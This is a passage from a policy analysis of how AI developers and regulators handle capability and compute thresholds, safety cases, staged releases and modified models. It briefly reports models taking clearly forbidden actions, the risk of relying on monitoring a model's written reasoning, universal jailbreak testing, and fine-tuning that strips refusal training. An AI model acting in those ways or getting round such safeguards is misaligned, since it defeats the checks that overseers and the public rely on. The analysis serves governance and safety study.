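Staff can also interpret an unclear score in the company's favor, or the company can reword the threshold. None of this requires bad faith, since people who want to release a model may stop testing once they get a convenient result and sincerely believe it. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than an employee missing from a payroll.

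Kleven and Waseem compared the incomes that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was an actual change in earnings. Most capability findings can't be checked this way because no independent party reports a second figure.

### Too few models near the compute thresholds

Nobody appears to have published a bunching estimate for models near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and a convincing one would be hard to produce because there are so few models. The French researchers could count thousands of firms, while the high end of Kumar and Manning's forecast is only about 300 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and only some of these will be close to the threshold.

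If a smooth curve predicts 10 models in a narrow band just below the threshold, the actual number would often be anywhere from 7 to 13 by chance alone. Researchers would need to find about 16 to rule out chance with the usual 95 percent confidence.

Researchers would also need accurate figures. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, training time or performance. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵. Errors of this size would spread any spike across both sides of the threshold. The European Commission receives exact figures from developers that notify it of a crossing, but developers just below the threshold, whose figures researchers need most, don't have to file anything.

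Models could also bunch below a threshold for reasons other than avoiding the duty, such as a shortage of chips or a popular size of computing cluster. Researchers could check for this as Alvero and colleagues did, by looking at the years before the law and at sizes where no duty begins. There is little data for such a comparison yet, because the American laws that use 10²⁶ operations are less than a year old or not yet in force, and the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

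The absence of a visible spike is therefore weak evidence that developers ignore the thresholds.

### Pressure not to declare a crossing

The best evidence from AI concerns capability thresholds and comes from Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain that the heavy burden of crossing one of the old policy's higher thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it, and that Anthropic cited this problem as one reason for the change.

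The employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy has described feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against theft by states once that happened, which the employee thought impossible in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Declaring a crossing could have badly damaged the company, and the employee expected the public to gain little from it. The employee still did not think that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

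This is first-hand testimony about an incentive, from someone who was arguing for looser commitments. It does not show that Anthropic ever misjudged a model, but the test results left a lot of room for interpretation, so it could have. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. Those results no longer let it argue strongly that the risk is low, but they do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

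Anthropic says it took precautions in unclear cases, as it did with the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk without them was high. But Anthropic found that it could introduce these safeguards at a reasonable cost, whereas it thought one company might be unable to achieve the next level alone. It rewrote its policy before a finding could trigger that level.

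In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold for automated research. This is what we would expect if companies are more willing to declare a crossing when doing so is less burdensome. But Anthropic had also changed the threshold's definition and become answerable to investors for what it disclosed, and either change may also have influenced the declaration.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of the rewrite, endorses the harsher view that if a company cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed, though the company deserves some credit for noticing the problem. If a developer had to stop whenever its safety argument was too weak, but was also the one judging that argument, it would be under pressure to find the argument strong enough rather than to find the model below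 the threshold.

Anthropic's new Risk Reports mostly remove the incentive to understate risk, because staff can report that the risk is high without automatically forcing the company to stop. The disadvantage is that an honest report of high risk no longer guarantees that anything will change.

### Do the gains from scale outweigh the cost?

One objection is that no leading developer would limit its best model to avoid writing a safety case. A more capable model can bring in far more money than a safety case costs. In the invented example, if developers lost 100 times as much value by shrinking a model, the affected range would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Only developers whose ideal model was less than about 5 percent above the threshold would stay below it.

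This is a good reason to expect little bunching at 10²⁵ FLOP among the largest developers, whose biggest models are far above it. It applies less well to a smaller company that would only just cross the threshold and expects little benefit from the extra computation. The banks are a useful comparison for such a company, because some held back over rules that cost about half a percent of their profits or less.

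The objection also assumes that the duty is mainly paperwork. A developer that has to delay a release until its safety case is good enough loses revenue in the meantime, and perhaps its lead over competitors. These losses grow with the value of the model. Large gains from scale therefore make a developer less likely to build a smaller model, but give it more reason to conclude that the large one is below the threshold.

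OpenAI's pause in some of its internal work with Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept such burdens. But by the time OpenAI formally declared the threshold crossed, it considered its safeguards good enough for release. It would be a harder test if a company had to declare a crossing with no prospect of adequate safeguards soon and a competitor about to release a similar model.

### Making avoidance less attractive

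A regulator can reduce bunching by making the duty more gradual. Pakistan did this with income tax in 2008, when it let wage earners choose an alternative schedule without sudden jumps in the amount owed. Bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the points where marginal rates rose under the new schedule.

In the invented example, a duty could cost nothing at the threshold and 0.05 for each unit of size above it. For a model 0.4 units above the threshold, it would cost 0.02, the same as the single step. Only developers within 0.05 of the threshold would stop there, compared with 0.2 under the single step. But developers above that range would make their models 0.05 units smaller, because each extra bit of size would add to the cost.

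A safety argument is harder to divide than a tax, since half an argument does not show that a model is safe. A regulator could instead require developers below the threshold to do more of the preparation, such as thorough testing and good record-keeping. If they had already done three-quarters of the work, crossing the threshold would cost only 0.005 more, and the range in which developers stop short would be half as wide. However, this would mean extra work on models that are probably harmless. Several thresholds would also spread the cost, as they did for banks, but only if tests can reliably distinguish the levels.

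Outside measurement deals more directly with misreporting. Cloud providers' records of how much computation their customers use play much the same role as payroll records. Independent testers could run capability tests with a fixed minimum of time, computing budget and extra training. But outside measurements only help if the duty depends on them. In the French case, the state already had accurate payroll data but did not use it to enforce the 50-employee rules.

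Other rules can close particular loopholes:

- **Adding up related work.** The Seveso directive does this for substances with similar hazards, and New York's law does it for a model's original training and later fine-tuning.
- **Fixing the wording in advance.** If a company rewords a threshold, the new version could apply only to models that it has not yet begun to test.
- **Making a crossing permanent.** According to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, banks must run stress tests once their assets have exceeded $10 billion for four consecutive quarters. That spares a bank that crosses briefly, but another bank could dip below the threshold in time to restart the count. An AI developer should not be able to cancel a crossing with a later, lower score on the same model.

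Penalties deter avoidance only if they are large enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose a safety argument would cost a developer $20 million, including delays, and officials would have a one in ten chance of discovering deliberately weak testing. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed $200 million for a company with a turnover of more than about $7 billion.

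It would still be difficult to prove that a developer tested badly on purpose. A rule can avoid the need for such proof by treating a model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer shows that it is safely below. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this. Under such a rule, the developer would have to test thoroughly to escape the duty. The reviewer would need to judge how thorough the testing was, because a low score from a weak test would otherwise look like proof that the model was below the threshold.

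## What applies between crossing a threshold and finishing the argument?

Few policies or laws have detailed rules for this period. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which had the most complete rules, required the company to act quickly to reduce the risk and, if that failed, to withdraw the model. Anthropic's current policy mainly sets deadlines for publishing an analysis, and the model can stay in use in the meantime. OpenAI and Google DeepMind delay some uses until safeguards or a safety case are ready, but neither sets a deadline for finishing them.

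### Why the argument comes late

Developers often discover that a model has crossed a threshold late in training or afterwards, because the last stages of training add many of its useful abilities and customers may find others after release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

Finishing the argument then takes more time, because testers can plan their attacks on the safeguards in advance but have to carry them out on the new model. Once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it took 25 days to announce that its safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company released a model of the same class to the public 15 weeks later.

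### Anthropic's 2025 rules as a timeline

Anthropic's version 2.2 specified what the company could do at most stages, from the first warning sign to an approved argument. For a model approaching the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the rules were roughly these:

| Stage | Further training | Use inside the company | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Warning sign.** Early tests show that the model is notably more capable than the last fully tested one. | Allowed | Unclear | Not yet |
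| **2. Full tests.** Staff ideally reach a decision within about a month. | Allowed | Unclear | Not yet |
| **3. Threshold crossed or not ruled out.** The stricter safeguards are not ready. | Paused for any model at least as capable | Only with interim measures | Only with interim measures |
| **4. Weights secure.** The safeguards against misuse are still not ready. | Allowed | With access controls and monitoring | Only with interim measures |
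| **5. Argument approved.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept a report on the safeguards, and staff have ruled out the next threshold. | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic's interim measures could be faster or simpler than the full safeguards but had to give the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some of the model's answers, sending questions on a risky subject to a less capable model, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the released model with one below the threshold. If it could not protect the weights, it would delete them. It expected that it would rarely need these last resorts.

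"The same level of assurance" is a demanding condition, because a developer needs an argument to show that its measures meet it. A crude measure makes that argument easier. For example, a developer that blocks every question about viruses doesn't have to show that its filter can distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

Anthropic wrote these rules for situations where safeguards are missing and gave less thought to those where the argument is unfinished. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, it also had to make an affirmative case about misaligned goals, but the policy did not specify what Anthropic could do with the model while staff were still writing that case.

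### Deadlines in the current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer has a general rule that stops training or use at stage 3. Outside the situations that depend on competitors, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Its firm duties concern publication. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

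The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination. If staff have already used the model for three weeks by then, the public might not see the analysis until 51 days after the first use. The rule also doesn't cover an internal model whose only new danger is its knowledge of weapons. But when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish an analysis with the release.

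Outside review of a Risk Report comes later still. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore arrive up to 37 days after the Board and the Trust receive the report, and the chief executive has normally approved it by then. Anthropic is trying to have the review done before the chief executive's approval and may later require this.

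Other rules start from different events:

| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer learns that it will | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Release on the European market | Model report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| **OpenAI** | A finding of High or Critical capability | No date; safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
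| **Google DeepMind** | A critical capability level | No date; a safety case before general release, and before large-scale internal use at the AI research levels |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | Release, or internal use that could pose a catastrophic risk | Published report by the release date; a summary on internal use, normally every three months |

Notification to the EU can come before training ends, because developers plan large amounts of computation in advance. Under the Code, a developer has four weeks from notification to finalize its safety framework. It can take an extra 15 business days over the model report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly submits an interim report. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but the detailed evidence can follow in the full report.

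The Code also contains something close to an interim duty. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before continuing, if necessary by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. But this duty depends on the developer's own finding, so it gives little protection while the developer is still deciding.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and the adequacy of its safeguards at the same time, so formally there was no interim period. The restrictions that mattered were the precautionary ones already in place. A rule that takes effect only after a formal finding can therefore miss most of the period it should cover.

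None of the three state laws sets a deadline that starts when a model crosses a capability threshold. A model that becomes dangerous just after a quarterly summary could be in internal use for about three months before the state hears of it, unless it causes an incident that the company has to report sooner.

### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards without a finding

Anthropic avoided the gap in 2025 by preparing its safeguards in advance. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 that February, it judged the model to be far enough below the weapons threshold. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for making biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It decided to put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were necessary.

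Anthropic also began testing the new filters before that model was ready. Working with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it put the filters on Sonnet 3.7 and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The testers found a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic worked out how to block them.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It announced the ASL-3 safeguards when it released the model. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the release to 22 May. As its policy required, Anthropic had also ruled out the need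 for the next level, ASL-4.

The filters checked users' requests and the model's answers, and at first blocked only help with biological weapons. Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorize access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

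This is the best example so far of a developer acting under uncertainty. Anthropic could release the model with stronger protection without delaying it, and it expected the filters to add only moderate computing costs. But the safeguards were less complete than they appeared, since the filters did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

Precaution also made the original question less urgent, and it was still open more than nine months later. If the safeguards worked, the delay matters little for Opus 4, but it matters more for everyone else because Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic later conceded that its own uncertainty had left it with "a weak external case" for such action.

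### Claude Mythos Preview and a release in stages

Mythos Preview presented a harder problem because the safeguards for releasing it widely did not exist yet. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

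A day is very little time for such a decision. By April, Anthropic had reported rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions. Late in its evaluation, it had also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the models' abilities and rely too much on monitoring their written reasoning. It still judged the risk of catastrophe low, but it was less confident that Mythos Preview had not crossed the automated research threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

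The tests also showed that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and the company said the policy had not required this restriction. So no rule determined how long the restriction should last or what Anthropic had to show before ending it.

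In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and refine them there before releasing models like Mythos widely. In the month before the release, Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

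The main safeguard was the kind of interim measure that version 2.2 had described. When a filter detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The same happens with apparent attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad, so most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

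The evidence for these safeguards was fairly strong but incomplete. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent them all. It therefore argued that finding the remaining jailbreaks would take attackers enough time and money that Anthropic could stop them before they did widespread damage. That standard is reasonable, but meeting it depends on how quickly Anthropic notices an attack, which the bug bounty did not measure.

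The release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both versions. Anthropic shut them down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same code.

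Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would essentially halt all new frontier model releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

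Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison with weaker models is relevant because a weakness that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to withdraw a model. The underlying problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand what kind of failure would justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it.

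### How nuclear facilities operate with a suspected flaw

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants that contractors run under safety analyses approved by the department. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 830.203, a contractor that learns that its analysis may be inadequate must:

1. put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until it has evaluated the problem;
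2. notify the department;
3. determine whether the problem goes beyond what the department has approved, and promptly report the answer;
4. submit its safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions it introduced in the first step.

A possible flaw is enough to trigger the duty, so the contractor cannot postpone it by continuing to investigate. The department's guidance allows hours or days, but not weeks, to confirm that there may be a problem. A contractor that wants to keep operating while it works on a permanent solution can ask the department to approve a "justification for continued operation", a temporary safety argument with its own restrictions.

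Commercial reactors have fixed time limits for many faults, so plant staff don't have to decide under pressure how long to keep running with one. A typical license gives the operator 72 hours to repair a failed emergency diesel generator when the plant has two. If the operator misses that deadline, it must take the reactor out of power operation within 6 hours and bring it to a cold shutdown within 36.

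Shutdowns can cause long delays. Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most work at its plutonium facility in June 2013 because of weaknesses in its precautions against accidental chain reactions, and took more than three years to resume all of it.

An AI developer has a simpler fallback than a nuclear operator, since it can usually switch customers back to its previous model within hours. But this works only while the developer controls the weights, because it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded or stolen. Under their own policies, developers also decide for themselves when to lift the restrictions.

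### What each response costs

Stopping all training and use gives the most protection, but the longer the argument takes, the more it delays the company. Suppose a company produces a new model every 12 weeks. If each argument takes 4 weeks, the company would spend a third of its time stopped. If it takes 15 weeks, as long as Anthropic took to go from internal use of Mythos Preview to a public release, the next model would be due before the company had finished the argument for the last one. A second team could work on the next argument in parallel, but every model would still come out 15 weeks late.

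A developer under that pressure may also shorten its tests. Anthropic's first policy required a full evaluation every three months, but the company later extended the interval to six because the shorter one had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It finished one round three days late to improve the testing.

A developer that continues under limits gives up less than one that stops, and it can learn from actual use. The Glasswing partners, for example, could repair software with Mythos Preview while others had no access to it. But limiting customers' access does not address misuse by employees or sabotage by the model, risks that come mainly from internal use. A developer that restricts a release because it fears hackers may still give the model wide access to the company's own systems.

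Applying the stricter safeguards provisionally avoids most of the delay, if those safeguards already exist. Much of the burden falls on users. The filters on Fable 5 affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch. Suppose there were a million sessions, 100 of them dangerous, and the filters affected exactly 5 percent. Even if the filters caught all 100, 49,900 of the 50,000 affected sessions would be harmless. Most of those users would still get an answer from a good model, but a biologist would lose most of the new model's benefit.

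Provisional safeguards can also become permanent without anyone finishing the argument. With a new model every few months, staff have little reason to go back to an old one, and the same question remains open for the next model. An expiry date like the one on a nuclear operator's temporary justification would force a decision.

The remaining option is to require the argument before a model reaches the threshold. This removes the gap if the forecast is right, but the developer has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. It can still do much of the work, such as mapping the routes to harm, securing its computers, recruiting testers and trying the safeguards on an earlier model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7. If 9 weeks of a 12-week argument don't depend on the new model, doing them in advance leaves a gap of 3 weeks. The developer wastes work if the model turns out less capable than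 expected, and has a false sense of readiness if it turns out more capable.

Early preparation makes provisional safeguards possible, but neither helps if a model turns out to need safeguards that nobody has built. A rule could then copy the reactor licenses and give the developer a fixed period, such as 30 days, under tight limits on training and internal use. After that, the developer would have to return to its previous model unless somebody outside the company granted an extension. Too short a period would encourage hasty arguments, and one longer than the interval between models would rarely have any effect.

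## When does a modified or derived model need a new argument?

A modified model needs a new argument when the change undermines something the old argument relied on. An argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability fails if the model gains that ability, and an argument from safeguards fails if someone removes them. The legal tests match this principle only loosely. The European Union's main test is based on how much computation the modifier used, and California lets each developer decide which changes are large enough to matter.

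### What can change

| Change | Can it raise capability? | Can it weaken safeguards? | Does training compute register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning:** a short round of extra training on chosen examples | Yes, usually in a narrow area | Yes, sometimes by accident | Yes, but the amount is often tiny |
| **Further training** on a large scale | Yes, broadly | Yes, if new abilities outgrow old protections | Yes |
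| **Merging:** combining the weights of several models | Yes | Yes | The merging itself takes almost none; the EU also counts the computation behind the merged weights |
| **Distillation:** training a model on a stronger model's outputs | Yes | Yes, because the new model may not learn the old one's refusals | Only in part; the stronger model's own training does not count in the EU |
| **Removing safeguards** | No, but it exposes abilities the model already had | Yes | Barely, or not at all if the safeguard was a separate filter |
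| **New tools**, such as a web browser or the power to run programs | Yes | Yes, if the filters do not cover the new tool | No |
| **More computation at run time** | Yes | Not directly | No |

A test based on training compute therefore works best for large-scale further training, which uses the most compute of any change in the table, and worst for new tools and missing filters, which can leave the weights unchanged.

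### How much a cheap change can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Most of these techniques improved results on a relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP improved that much, it would do as well on that test as a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold, but its official compute total would barely rise. The gain might not extend beyond that one test.

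In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, using worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a few millionths of the compute used in the original training. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when it was made to reason for longer. The contest had only 30 problems, and the fine-tuning probably drew out ability that was already there. But a safety argument based on the lower score would still have understated what the model could do.

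Distillation can teach a small model more than it would learn by itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that a small model trained on answers from its much larger R1 model solved 73 percent of the problems in a mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47 percent. However, mathematics is easy to score, and these results don't show how much distillation would help with tasks like weapons design.

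Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a very small amount of fine-tuning could undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some of that training was lost even when the user fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless examples. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it.

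### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run starts. These changes never give the developer a new model to report, but it must keep assessing and reducing the model's systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. The test for new models applies only to downstream companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out.

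A downstream company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the text of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025), the Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The guidelines also give a standard approximation for the training compute of a large language model:

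*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit for a modifier is a third of this:

| | Tokens | Computation | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
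| The modifier's limit | 3.3 trillion | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100% |
| A fine-tune that strips the safeguards | 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.0003% |

The fine-tune in this example would have to be more than 300,000 times larger to reach the limit. The number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out, and a modifier exceeds the limit only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative limit to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. But the number of tokens doesn't measure what the modifier trained the model to do.

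The rule also has some odd results:

- **A larger original allows a larger modification.** If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier can use up to 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. A company that trains its own model from scratch takes on the duties at a tenth of that.
- **Knowing less can mean owing more.** If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, its limit falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the example above, a modifier that used 5 × 10²⁴ would be over the limit only if it didn't know how the model had been trained.
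- **Modifications can add up.** Three companies in a row could each add 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same model and nearly double its total. Each would be below a third of what it started with.

A modifier that crosses the limit with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, including risk assessment. For less powerful models, a modifier only has to document its own changes and the data it used. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would cross the limit at first, and described it as mainly forward-looking.

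The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning is not meant to create provider duties. It also states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case must be assessed individually. The Commission could therefore argue that a fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk even though it used very little computation. The modifier would have a strong reply, because the FAQ describes the one-third limit as the specific circumstance in which modifiers become providers.

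### Merging and distillation under the EU threshold

The same guidelines also determine which compute counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the result counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is presumed to pose systemic risk, even though merging them took almost no compute. This rule may cover some harmless models, but it prevents a developer from training a large model in pieces to stay below the threshold.

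A developer that distills a stronger model into a new one has to count the computation used to generate the training examples, including any it later discards, unless the examples are publicly accessible. It does not have to count the computation that trained the stronger model.

Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model generates 10 billion tokens of private examples. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 10²² FLOP. If the new model's own training takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its total is still about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold. This total excludes the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the stronger model, even though that training indirectly produced some of the new model's ability.

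A practical reason for the exemption is that a strict rule would be almost impossible to apply, because a developer often cannot know how much computation went into a competitor's model, and many web pages now contain text written by AI. But the exemption makes distillation the easiest way around a compute threshold, and only a test of the new model's abilities would reveal what it had gained.

### How California treats modified models

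California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run together with compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ more in reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold.

The result is less clear if a second company downloads the model and does the reinforcement learning itself. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". On a plain reading, neither company has used enough, so the finished model could exceed the threshold without any developer owing the duties.

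A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model that is already covered. The law does not define this phrase, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could therefore count new tools as a substantial modification, while another counts only retraining.

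Under the vetoed SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Otherwise, it would have remained a derivative of the original, as Foley (2024) explains, and the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk also applied to derivatives.

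An earlier draft apparently used a relative limit of one quarter. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the draft required the original developer to give modifiers enough information to determine whether they had exceeded the limit. This handles missing information better than the EU's lower fallback limit, because the developer that has the figure must disclose it.

SB 1047 also covered changes that an operation count cannot measure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools or data, removing safeguards against misuse, and combining the model with other software. The only changes SB 53 lists in its operation count are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and giving a model a new tool does not fit this list well.

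### Judging by changed behavior

Regulators could instead compare what a model does before and after a change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure the difference directly and a way to estimate it with fewer resources. The study was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

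The first method gives each version a score on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences. In this invented example, the original scores 3 on every ability:

| | Scores | Sum of the changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Version B | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum. If a developer makes several changes in the same direction, their sizes add up to the total distance from the original, so small steps are easy to track. But A and B are equally far from the original by this measure, although B is probably the greater concern for a safety argument because a dangerous leap is likely to be in one area. A regulator could set limits on both figures.

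The second method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Suppose both versions get 70 percent of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 49 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so their expected agreement is 52 percent. If the two versions agree on 88 percent, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A value of 1 means they always agree with full confidence, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

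Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing ability scores to comparing answers, because a general-purpose model is meant to do many things and the results of comparing answers depend heavily on which questions the tester picks. For a safety argument, that dependence is an advantage, because a tester checking whether an old argument about weapons still holds should ask about weapons, and ideally repeat the tests that the argument cited.

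Neither method would necessarily detect that a model's safeguards had been removed. A model that has stopped refusing requests may have the same knowledge as before, in which case its scores would not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. They also treat better prompts, new tools and different ways of sampling answers as changes to the surrounding system, not to the model. A safety argument usually covers the whole system, so someone would have to test the system as well.

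Because full testing is burdensome, the study also describes how to find a cheaper stand-in:

1. Choose one kind of modification and some measures of its size, such as computation, data or the share of weights changed.
2. Apply the modification at different strengths to several models.
3. Test how far each model's abilities have moved.
4. If one of the measures predicts the movement well, use it to set the limit.

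A single compute limit, such as one third of the original model's training compute, is unlikely to work for every kind of modification. Storing a model's weights at lower precision involves no training, so a limit on training compute would never cover it. Researchers could store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits to see when their abilities begin to suffer. Some fine-tuning methods also achieve the same change with much less computation than others, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

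Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a limit for how different a model must be before it counts as new. Setting one is a policy choice, and they expect it to require data on how many modified models would count as new under each limit.

### When a developer reuses an old argument

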